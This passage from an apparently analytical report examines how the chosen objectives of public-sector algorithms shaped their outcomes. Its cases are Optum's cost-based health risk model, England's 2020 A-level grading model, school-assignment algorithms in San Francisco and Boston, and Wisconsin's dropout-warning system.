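Payers also have a financial reason to predict cost, since they have to cover it. The patients in the study belonged to risk-based contracts, under which a hospital typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients cost. Insurers also use such forecasts to set prices. In a white paper on a related product, the health services company Optum recommends its risk models for finding care management candidates, for actuarial analysis and for underwriters' pricing. Underwriters need to know next year's cost, so a hospital that uses the same forecast to decide which patients get a nurse is using an objective that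 comes from insurance.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme aimed partly to save money. But they note that such programmes do not generally reduce total costs. These programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. So total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that wanted savings.

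The developer followed an industry standard, and the hospital turned the resulting score into a rule for offering care. Nobody had to decide that spending mattered more than illness. As with the car-loan leads in the previous section, people kept using the original word, in this case "need", after the target had become cost.

Illness is also only a proxy for how much the programme would help a patient. The researchers point out that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most. The Washington State study of Medicaid patients gives some reason to doubt that, because ranking patients by risk favoured largely different people than ranking them by expected benefit. Predicting illness instead of cost would make the programme fairer to Black patients, but it would not show that the programme was reaching the people it could help.

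### What the manufacturer and regulators did

The study did not name the product, but press reports, including PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns a large health insurer.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then worked together to change what the model predicted from future cost to an index that combined cost and health, keeping its data and training method the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues described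 this as an initial step and hoped that a future version of the product would include a better measure of health.

Optum was more defensive in public, where it called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", according to Healthcare Finance News. In a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the company argued that customers should combine the cost model with other information, above all "the doctor's expertise".

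The study had tested how much doctors' expertise corrected the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias. A warning to use the scores alongside medical judgement would not have solved the problem, although Optum was right that the hospital had decided how to use them.

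New York's regulators responded within days of the study, years before federal rules specifically addressed discrimination by clinical algorithms. On 25 October 2019, the state's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to stop using Impact Pro, and any other data analytics program it used, unless it could show that the program did not discriminate by race, according to Government Technology.

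Some health systems checked their own software for similar faults. In November 2019, the University of Chicago's business school set up an initiative to help them. Its director recalls in Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* that the initiative hardly needed to advertise because people came to it.

Obermeyer and colleagues based the playbook on work with dozens of organisations, and they write that a badly chosen target was by far the most common cause of bias they found. For example, the models clinics use to predict missed appointments learn from all missed appointments, including those of patients who wanted to come but could not get there. Many emergency departments sort patients partly by how many resources staff expect them to use, and that expected use varies with race and insurance as well as urgency.

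Clinicians defined the goal at one academic medical centre, where the researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then tested the existing triage system against that list. The system caught critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. At a health plan in the same programme of work, a committee that included patients wrote the rules for using and buying algorithms, but it did not set the target of any particular model.

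### Do health systems still use cost?

Cost-based scoring remains in use. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) write in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that a common strategy is to predict patients' expenses and offer extra care to those likely to cost most. But they cite the 2019 study for this, so their review is weak evidence of what health systems do now.

Vendors' documents are more informative. *Can MARA predict high-cost health plan members* (Lester and Baird, 2024), by two actuaries at the consulting firm Milliman, describes how insurers and employers look for people likely to become expensive so that they can offer them care management. Milliman tested its own models for racial bias after the 2019 study, using similar measures. It says the models do not use past costs as an input, partly to avoid giving high scores to people who receive unnecessary care (Milliman,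 2020). That may help, but a model without past costs as an input can still have future cost as its target.

Impact Pro is still on the market. Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* promises to find the people who "will benefit most" from health programmes, and lists spending forecasts among the product's features. Researchers have also continued to use high spending as the target. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) presents an AI model as an improvement because it identified more of the highest-spending members.

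None of these sources reports how many health systems rely on cost. Predicting cost is sometimes appropriate. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses predicted spending to decide how much to pay private insurers for each member, so spending is the natural target. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that a formula based on past spending can still carry old inequalities into future payments.

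Some states now use targets other than cost for care management. Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) describes a Maryland model that predicts hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, based on federal indicators. This target resembles the avoidable-cost target in the 2019 experiment but counts admissions instead of dollars.

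California has gone furthest by addressing the problem in law. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires algorithms that assess risk among members of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, to consider more than cost and past use of care in order to reduce racial and other biases. The state must also report the measures it uses.

The state's health care department has since built its own system. It uses separate models for adults and children to predict medical crises, housing insecurity and failure to get recommended care, according to DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026). The last target directly addresses the fault in the cost model, which predicts low costs for people who go without care. Academics from four universities helped design the system, and the department consulted health plans and an advisory group that included consumer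 organisations.

Officials still had to decide who would count as high-risk. They capped the group at about 10 per cent of members because health plans could not follow up many more. They then set the thresholds so that each model would find a similar share of the people it was meant to identify, partly because this worked well across racial and language groups. In tests on past data, more than half of the adults in the high-risk group went on to have one of the predicted problems, but the group included only 23 per cent of all adults who did.

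From 1 January 2027, Medi-Cal health plans will have to use the state's risk groups when they decide whom to contact first. They can keep their existing tools, since DHCS's *About RSST* presents the system as an addition. The state's models rely on insurance claims and enrolment records, so they can detect a missed check-up but not an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. They also predict who is likely to have problems, but not whether extra help would prevent those problems.

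## Why did the public reject the exam-grading algorithm it had been consulted on?

In March 2020, the government cancelled England's summer exams to slow the spread of Covid-19. They included A levels, which many pupils take at 18 and universities use to choose students. A statistical model calculated the grades instead, lowering almost 40 per cent of teachers' estimates. The government abandoned the model on 17 August, four days after pupils got their results.

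Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, consulted on its approach in April, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed with its aims. It published its full method on results day in an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed the episode in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It considers that the lessons also apply to AI, although the model used fixed formulas rather than machine learning.

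### The limit on grades came before the model

Neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual had a plan for cancelling a whole exam season, according to the *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025). On 16 March 2020, officials sent the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, a paper setting out their aims. They wanted to help pupils move on to college or university on time, maintain the value of grades, keep disadvantaged pupils from losing out, and protect pupils' mental health.

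The health department preferred to postpone the exams until September if schools had to close. Education officials worried that months of studying at home would harm disadvantaged pupils. Another option was to cancel the exams and use teachers' estimates, adjusted to a common standard. The officials warned that the adjustment would probably lower the estimates and "may lead to a high level of challenge".

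The government chose to cancel the exams. On 31 March, Williamson directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". This left little room for the number of top grades to rise, so if teachers' estimates turned out to be generous, Ofqual would have to lower many of them.

Ofqual is independent of ministers and answers to Parliament. The law requires it only to "have regard to" a minister's direction, which is weaker than a duty to obey. But Ofqual has its own legal duty to maintain standards over time, so the direction reinforced what it was already inclined to do.

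Helen MacNamara, a Cabinet Office official, reviewed these events a week after the reversal in *Exam results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020). She found it striking that nobody had tested the decision to prioritise preventing grade inflation. She contrasted that decision with the government's generosity elsewhere in the pandemic, such as the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home.

### What people agreed to

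The consultation ran from 15 to 29 April and had 42 questions. Ofqual's analysis, *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*, records 12,623 responses, including 4,325 from parents and carers and 3,849 from teachers. Only 943 came from pupils in Year 11 (ages 15 to 16) or above, who had the most at stake. Ofqual noted that the responses did not necessarily represent the views of people who had not responded.

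| Proposal | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The aims of the adjustment | 89% |
| Schools should submit a grade for each pupil and a rank order | 82% |
| No statistical correction for possible teacher bias against particular groups | 64% |
| More weight on statistical predictions than on teachers' grades | 54% |
| No allowance for schools whose results were rising or falling | 45% |

Almost everyone agreed with the aims, but far fewer supported the choices that would decide who lost out. Pupils were also warier than adults. Of pupils in Year 11 and above, 64 per cent supported using grades and rankings, compared with 89 per cent of teachers.

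The first aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in their exams. A parent could reasonably take this to mean that their own child would get the right grade. The model was designed for a slightly different purpose, to give each school the right number of each grade and use teachers' rankings to share them out. For a pupil who was much better than the school's past pupils, the two aims could lead to very different grades.

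Respondents knew that Ofqual planned to use schools' past results and pupils' earlier attainment. They could not see the model, because Ofqual was still testing alternatives in April and May. Nobody could tell them how many grades the model would lower, because teachers did not submit their grades until June. Ofqual did not ask whether the national distribution of grades should stay the same. It treated a stable distribution as government policy and consulted on how to achieve it.

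Some people spotted the main problem anyway. One parent pointed out that a ranking gave teachers no way to show that a child was far ahead of the rest of the class.

Jon Coles, a former senior education official who ran a large group of schools, sent a much longer objection. In *Awarding grades at GCSE and A level* (Coles, 2020), he argued that a grade that was too low would do more harm than one that was too high, because the pupil could lose a university place. He also doubted that past results were a good guide. In about two-thirds of schools, the share of pupils getting at least a grade 4 in GCSE English language, an exam taken at 16, changed by more than 2.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2019. Coles asked Ofqual to publish how many pupils its model would have marked down in earlier years.

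### How the model worked

For each subject in each school, the model went through these steps:

1. It calculated the share of the school's past pupils who had reached each grade or better.
2. It compared this year's pupils with those past pupils. Using national data on how A-level results relate to earlier GCSE results, it predicted grades for both groups and took the difference.
3. It added that difference to the school's past results, which gave a predicted distribution of grades.
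4. It handed out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, starting at the top.
5. It placed pupils from all schools on a common scale and moved the grade boundaries to match a national prediction for the subject. This could change the grade of a pupil near a boundary.

The formula for the third step is:

P = c + r × (q − p)

P is the predicted share of pupils at a given grade or better, and c is the share of past pupils who reached it. The model's prediction from GCSE results is q for this year's pupils and p for past pupils. The last term, r, is the share of pupils with GCSE records, this year or in the past, whichever is lower, and it reduces the adjustment when records are missing.

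Teachers' own grades appear nowhere in this formula. Ofqual used them only for small classes, where it had too few pupils to make a reliable prediction. It measured size with an average (the harmonic mean) that takes account of both this year's class and the past pupils:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5/pupils this year + 0.5/past pupils)

If the size was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the distribution. In between, Ofqual blended the two, giving teachers' grades a weight of (15 − size)/10.

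Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it knew this exception would push up results in small classes. It could have kept the national total down by marking larger classes more harshly, but rejected that as unfair to the pupils in them.

### A class of ten

Suppose a school has ten pupils taking A-level history. None of the 30 pupils it entered over the past three years got an A* (the highest grade) or an A. This year's class has better GCSE results, and 90 per cent of pupils have GCSE records, so r is 0.9.

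| Grade or better | Past pupils (c) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this year (q) | Result (P) | Pupils out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0.9% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 6% | 10% | 3.6% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 24% | 34% | 29% | 3 |
| C | 60% | 55% | 65% | 69% | 7 |
| D | 90% | 85% | 90% | 94.5% | 9 |
| E | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 10 |

The calculated size is exactly 15, so the model gives teachers' grades no weight. The class receives three Bs, four Cs, two Ds and an E. If the teachers had submitted an A*, an A, two Bs, three Cs and three Ds, the model would have lowered four of the ten grades.

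The best pupil drops from an A* to a B. The model adjusts for the stronger class, but at A* the adjustment is only 0.9 per cent of ten pupils, or about a tenth of one pupil, which rounds to zero. A small shift in the national boundaries might raise the B to an A, but not to an A*. The pupil's own GCSE results make almost no difference, because the model uses them only to describe the class as a whole.

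In a class half the size, the same pupil would probably have kept the A*. With 5 pupils this year and 15 in the past, the class size used in the calculation is 7.5, and teachers' grades get a weight of 75 per cent. If teachers gave one of the five pupils an A*, the predicted share at A* would be about 15 per cent, or 0.76 of a pupil, which rounds up to one.

### Who gained and who lost

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 39.1 per cent, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. It lowered about 280,000 grades in all, some 25,000 of them by two grades or more. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But by that measure, a one-grade drop counts as a success, even though it can decide whether a pupil gets a university place.

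Judged against the previous year, the results looked generous. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points nationally, and it rose in every type of school:

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
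| Selective | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Independent schools gained most, which MacNamara attributes to the exception for small classes. The same effect appears across subjects. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had small classes, the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, where 9 per cent did, it was 0.4 points above. The exception gave pupils in small classes a benefit of the doubt that pupils in large classes did not get, though nobody had designed it to favour private schools.

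Ofqual also compared results across social and ethnic groups and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that all four UK regulators ran similar checks and found that gaps between groups had not widened. Because these checks compared averages, they could not show whether a strong pupil in a weak school had received a fair grade. A model that projects past results forward will also reproduce any inequality in them.

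### The warnings before results day

Ofqual had known about this risk since the spring. According to MacNamara, Ofqual's response to the consultation discussed strong pupils in low-performing schools and schools that were improving. It concluded that it could not correct for either without being unfair to others.

On 24 June, Coles wrote to the education department to object that the model ignored teachers' grades in all but the smallest classes. Williamson met him on 15 July and then told Ofqual he was worried about how many grades the model would lower. According to the department, Ofqual replied that it could not make the model more flexible, and they then discussed appeals.

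On 31 July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, told the department that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 high-performing pupils who would lose out, depending on the version of the model. He suggested giving their names to universities so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this on to Ofqual, and the problem was again left to the appeals process. MacNamara calls this the wrong decision. She is probably right, since a pupil who wins an appeal in September may already have lost a university place. But helping even all 4,000 would have removed only some of the worst cases and left most of the 280,000 lowered grades unchanged.

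Scotland had published results from a similar model shortly before, and they caused a similar outcry. In England, the department announced that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published criteria for these appeals on 15 August, two days after results day, and suspended them hours later. Pupils protested outside the department's offices. Tes' *Revealed* (2020) reports that Ofqual's board met three times in one day to discuss going back to teachers' grades. The government held out for several days before giving way, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. It took protest to stop the model, although experts had described its main faults months earlier.

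### The case for the model

Teachers' grades were too high. If Ofqual had accepted them all, the share of grades at A or above would have risen from 25.2 per cent to 37.7 per cent, compared with a change of about one percentage point the year before. In interviews, almost all the teachers said they had generally estimated how a pupil would do on a good day. That is a natural way to help a pupil, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam.

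Some schools were also more generous than others. Without some adjustment, pupils with strict teachers would have lost university places to pupils with lenient ones. Pupils from other years, competing for the same places and jobs, would also have had reason to complain.

Ofqual had good reasons to trust teachers' rankings more than their grades. In the research it reviewed, about half of teachers' estimated grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Their rankings matched exam results quite well, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Ofqual also had evidence for ignoring upward trends in schools' results, since only 0.8 per cent of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016.

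The evidence that the model was accurate is weaker. In tests on 2019 results, it placed more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the tests left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject and assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly. Coles had asked for similar information in April, but Ofqual published the test results only after pupils had their grades.

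Coles wanted Ofqual to accept teachers' grades unless there was good evidence against them, and to tolerate slightly higher results nationally. He conceded that a dramatic rise would be unacceptable and require a different approach. The grades teachers submitted in June showed such a rise, so his milder method might have been abandoned too.

His argument about harm is stronger. Ofqual accepted that grades that were too low would have "far more significant consequences" for pupils. It considered allowing higher results for that reason, but cited Williamson's direction, the credibility of the grades and fairness to other years as reasons to keep results close to normal. A looser direction would have let Ofqual lower fewer grades, but it would not have helped every strong pupil in a weak school, because the model would still have relied on the school's past results.

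### What the reviews and the Covid Inquiry found

The Office for Statistics Regulation looked at all four UK countries. Each had used a different model and later reissued grades based on teachers' estimates. The review found that staff at the regulators had acted with honesty and integrity, and that winning public confidence in any model would have been difficult in the circumstances. It did not aim to judge how well each regulator performed.

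The review criticises the regulators for not publishing the full method in advance, which they avoided partly because they had little time and partly because they feared making pupils anxious or influencing teachers' grades. They also sought too little outside technical criticism. Their public opinion research asked mainly about how grades would be calculated, not about the effect on individuals. Few people reviewed individual results before release, although the review calls complaints about large drops "predictable". It also advises ministers who commission a model to ask whether its results would be acceptable even if they were "right".

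In her note, MacNamara puts more of the blame on the original aim. She wrote it quickly, from an initial timeline, and warned that it was too early for firm conclusions. She also criticised the centre of government, where she worked, for failing to hold the department and Ofqual to account. The department had asked about equality and unusual cases but had not tested the technical side of the model, which she doubted the department understood. An exam board had reported some very odd results, including a pupil with a D in maths and an A in further maths.

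The note became public because of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which held hearings on children and young people in September and October 2025. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the Inquiry that the algorithm had not worked, the BBC reports. The Inquiry also heard messages from August 2020 in which Simon Case, then a senior official in Johnson's office, called the reversal "the most awful governing I think I've ever seen", according to Schools Week. By early December 2026, the Inquiry had not published its report on children. Its most recent report was *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026).

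The evidence leaves some doubt about how much of the decision was Williamson's own. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took all the key decisions in the pandemic, though he was answering a question about closing schools (hearing transcript, *14 October 2025*, 2025). On exams, Oldroyd cites a record of a meeting on 18 March 2020 at which Williamson argued for moderated or predicted grades. He issued the direction to Ofqual 13 days later.

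## Who decides what school-placement and dropout-warning systems aim at?

England's exam model shared out a limited number of high grades. Many school districts have a similar task every year when a popular school has more applicants than places, and they use a matching algorithm to decide who gets in. These algorithms have mathematical guarantees that the exam model lacked, but a school board must still decide whether a place should go to a child who lives nearby, a child with a sister at the school or a child from a poor neighbourhood.

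### How deferred acceptance works

Many districts use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Families rank the schools they want, and the district's priority rules rank the pupils at each school. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Every pupil applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
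3. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list.
4. Each school compares its new applicants with those it has already accepted and keeps the ones with the highest priority. It may drop a pupil it accepted earlier.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no school rejects anyone. The acceptances then become final.

The result is "stable", meaning no pupil misses out on a school they prefer while someone with lower priority gets in. Of all stable results, it best satisfies the pupils' preferences, as Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) note in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*. Families also can't gain by listing schools in a false order, provided they can list as many as they like.

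Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe apply to three schools, Park, Hill and Lake, each of which has one place. Ana and Ben want Park most, then Hill, then Lake. Chloe wants Hill most, then Park, then Lake. Ana lives near Lake, Ben near Hill and Chloe near Park, and Ben has a sister at Park. In the lottery that breaks ties, Chloe comes first, Ana second and Ben third.

If the district puts neighbours first, the procedure takes five rounds:

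- Ana and Ben apply to Park. Neither lives nearby, so Park keeps Ana, who has the better lottery number. Hill keeps Chloe.
- Ben applies to Hill, lives nearby and displaces Chloe.
- Chloe applies to Park, lives nearby and displaces Ana.
- Ana applies to Hill, which keeps Ben.
- Ana applies to Lake and gets the place.

The district could instead put siblings first, or use only the lottery:

| Priority rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
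|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours first, then lottery | Lake (3rd choice) | Hill (2nd) | Park (2nd) |
| Siblings first, then lottery | Lake (3rd) | Park (1st) | Hill (1st) |
| Lottery only | Park (1st) | Lake (3rd) | Hill (1st) |

The pupils, their preferences and the procedure are the same in every row, and the assignment in every row is stable. Only the priority rule changes. Choosing that rule is therefore most of the policy decision, because it determines whether Ana or Ben ends up at the school nobody wanted.

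The choice of procedure matters too. Under the neighbourhood rule, Ben and Chloe would each prefer the other's place, but deferred acceptance doesn't let them swap because Ana has a better claim to Park than Ben does. An alternative called top trading cycles treats priority more like a right that pupils can trade. It would give Ben and Chloe their first choices and still send Ana to Lake. Its results never leave room for a swap that would help some pupils without hurting others, but it can't guarantee a stable result.

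### What San Francisco assumed about families

San Francisco used a variant of top trading cycles. The city's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated, so schools that take only local children are too. In 2011, the school district introduced a system that let families apply to any elementary school in the city. The district's first stated goal was to reverse "the trend of racial isolation" and stop underserved pupils from being concentrated in the same schools. The district also wanted fair access to opportunities and a transparent process. Siblings of current pupils had first priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores.

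For this to work, families had to know what they wanted, rank schools honestly, and have roughly equal means of learning about schools and travelling to them. The district also expected families to accept a disappointing result if someone could explain it, and hoped that competition for applicants would improve weak schools.

Robertson and colleagues tested these assumptions by interviewing 13 parents, reading 12 online discussions and analysing 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. None of the parents they interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many parents called it "the lottery" and thought it was mostly random, although it used chance only to break ties. Some tried to game it, even though they had no mathematical reason to. One parent had heard advice from some people to list as many schools as possible and from others to list only two.

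The applications show how differently families used the system:

| | Pupils with priority for low-scoring areas | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Share who got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average share of third-graders at their new school who met the state's English standard | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The algorithm's priority for pupils from low-scoring areas helped them, since only 31.6 per cent of third-graders met the standard at the average school in their own neighbourhoods. But these pupils still went to lower-scoring schools than other pupils did. If the district had judged the algorithm by how many pupils got their first choice, it would have considered the priority a great success.

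A high priority at a school does little for a family that can't get there. One parent without a car said a counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. Black parents had also told the district that their children faced racism in diverse classrooms, which could make a higher-scoring school less attractive.

In December 2018, the school board found that segregation had increased since the algorithm was introduced, and voted to replace it. Robertson and colleagues attribute the failure to the algorithm's objective. The algorithm satisfied preferences well, but those preferences already differed by race and income, so satisfying them could not produce mixed schools.

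That diagnosis is convincing, but the rise in segregation doesn't prove that the algorithm was responsible. Changes in who lived in the city or chose private schools could also have contributed. The interviews are better evidence of confusion than of the barriers that poor families face, because nearly all the parents came from households with a university degree. The researchers acknowledge that they heard from too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families.

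### Eight years of trying to replace it

SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops and simulations by Stanford researchers as part of the district's consultation on a new system. In December 2020, the board approved a plan to divide the city into zones and limit parents' applications to schools in their own zone, according to KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020).

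The district never put the zones in place. The Frisc reports in *SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again* that the district postponed them first because of the pandemic and then because of a plan to close schools, which it also shelved. Staff who later reviewed the zone maps found that the district's goals competed with one another. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap*, they also found that assignment rules alone could do little to change diversity. Even large zones could not guarantee every child a place close to home unless the district moved some of its programmes.

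The Stanford team published its findings on 2 November 2026, and *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the team's summary. The researchers estimated families' preferences from past applications and simulated different policies. Zones with reserved places would reduce the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools and keep children near home, but give families less choice. Citywide choice, with reserved places and priority by distance, could reduce segregation further but would be less predictable. No policy was best on every goal, so someone had to choose which goal mattered most.

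The board made that choice on 13 October 2026, when it voted 5–2 for a system that would guarantee every child a place at an elementary school near home. Families could still apply to citywide programmes, such as language programmes and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. The board rejected an option that would also have guaranteed a local place but let families apply to any school with room. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 per cent thought the rejected option would meet their needs and 48 per cent thought the chosen one would (Maxwell, 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*).

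Board members who supported the change argued that choice favours families with time to research schools, while schools in poorer areas lose pupils and money. One of them, Matt Alexander, said the lottery gave some families a way out without fixing the schools they left. Parents at the meeting feared that the plan would hurt lower-income families and people in the city's south-east by leaving them fewer ways out of a weak school. Both sides claimed to speak for poorer families, and the survey can't show which was right because it measured whether an option suited the people who answered.

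The vote set a direction, and SFUSD (2026) plans more meetings with families before a final vote on 13 April 2027. The new system would apply to children who enrol from the 2028–29 school year. The district has promised to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt the overhaul will work.

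The old system is still in use. In March 2026, it gave 69 per cent of pupils entering kindergarten, sixth grade or ninth grade their first choice, and SFUSD called the results the most predictable on record. In 2011, the district's first aim was to reduce racial isolation. It now gives unpredictability as its main reason for changing the system, and the neighbourhood guarantee follows from that.

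### Boston's school start times

Boston's 2017 dispute was about school start times. The city's school district staggers them so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, built an algorithm that could plan bus routes and choose start times together. It weighed the cost of buses against other aims, including later starts for teenagers, who tend to fall asleep late, and earlier finishes for young children.

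The district had surveyed families and staff about their preferred times, and in December 2017 the school committee unanimously approved the reform. But the schedule the district published gave most schools new times. Many elementary schools would start much earlier and finish in the early afternoon. Parents protested that they could not rearrange their jobs or pay for extra childcare, and the district withdrew the schedule before the end of the month.

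The designers argued that the old schedule was unfair too, because it gave schools with richer and whiter pupils more of the popular times. They saw their algorithm as a way for the district to compare trade-offs. They later reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the bus-routing part, which the district kept, saved about $5 million a year and took 50 buses off the road.

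Critics focused on how the district had used the algorithm. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that the algorithm had done what officials asked. A parent can support later starts for teenagers and still be unable to collect a six-year-old in the early afternoon. A survey of preferred times could not show how many parents were in that position, because nobody yet knew which schools' start times would change.

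The protests can't show that the plan was worse overall than the old schedule. Families who already had convenient times had the most to lose, and those who would have gained had less reason to protest. But the district asked low-paid parents with fixed hours to take on a large burden at short notice, and it had no good way to learn how large that burden was until it published the times.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

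Dropout-warning systems, by contrast, are meant to identify pupils who need help while there is still time to give it. By 2015, over half of American public schools had some version of one. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to help schools act before pupils dropped out or fell behind.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) chose on-time graduation, within four years of starting high school, as the outcome its Dropout Early Warning System would predict. Each pupil in the middle grades got a score from 0 to 100, based on attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results, demographic details and the school they attended. The statewide threshold was 78.5, with a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. A pupil counted as high-risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5. Schools could set their own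 threshold, according to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

The department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but Liu and colleagues report that it gave no firm instructions on how to respond and did not systematically record what schools did. A high risk score might lead to tutoring, counselling or no action.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders whose later results they knew. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The system was good at sorting pupils by risk, but it underestimated almost every pupil's chance of graduating.

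The system exaggerated the risk most for White pupils. White pupils who scored about 35 and non-White pupils who scored about 60 both graduated about 80 per cent of the time. Both scores were below the threshold and would count as high-risk. But a school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would reach the White pupils first, even though the state had built the system partly to narrow racial gaps.

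To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below a cut-off. These pupils were nearly identical, except that one group had a more serious label. If schools gave that group more help and the help worked, more of its pupils should have graduated.

| Change of label | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
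| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the same as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. The method also measures only the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off, so it can't show whether schools used the scores to help pupils who scored much lower.

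Other evidence is also mixed. In a trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, researchers assigned about half to adopt a warning system. According to Perdomo and colleagues, after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer pupils with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) describes the same trial more favourably and adds that fewer pupils failed courses. A year was too short to learn whether more pupils would graduate.

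### Help for pupils or help for schools?

Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as school size, budget and local income. From a test group of about 40,000 pupils, they took the 11 per cent whom each model rated least likely to graduate. Of the pupils the individual model chose, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those the school-based model chose.

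That difference may not matter. Each model flagged about 4,400 pupils. If a tutoring programme raised each flagged pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce about 220 extra graduates in either group. Schools could also spend money on smaller classes or better buildings, which they can't provide to one pupil at a time. Five high schools accounted for a tenth of all Wisconsin's dropouts.

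This argument assumes that help works equally well for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, which may not be true. Reminders about financial aid in New York worked best for students in the middle of the range, and tutoring might too. That could favour the school-based model, whose pupils had better attendance and test scores. A programme designed for pupils in serious difficulty, however, could favour the individual model.

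The school-based model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. England's exam algorithm had a similar fault, because it assessed strong pupils by their schools' past results. In Wisconsin, about 10 per cent of the test group were not high-risk under the school-based model even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues think these pupils' schools would have more staff time for them. They also warn against applying the findings to places that may have a very different social and geographic make-up, such as New York City.

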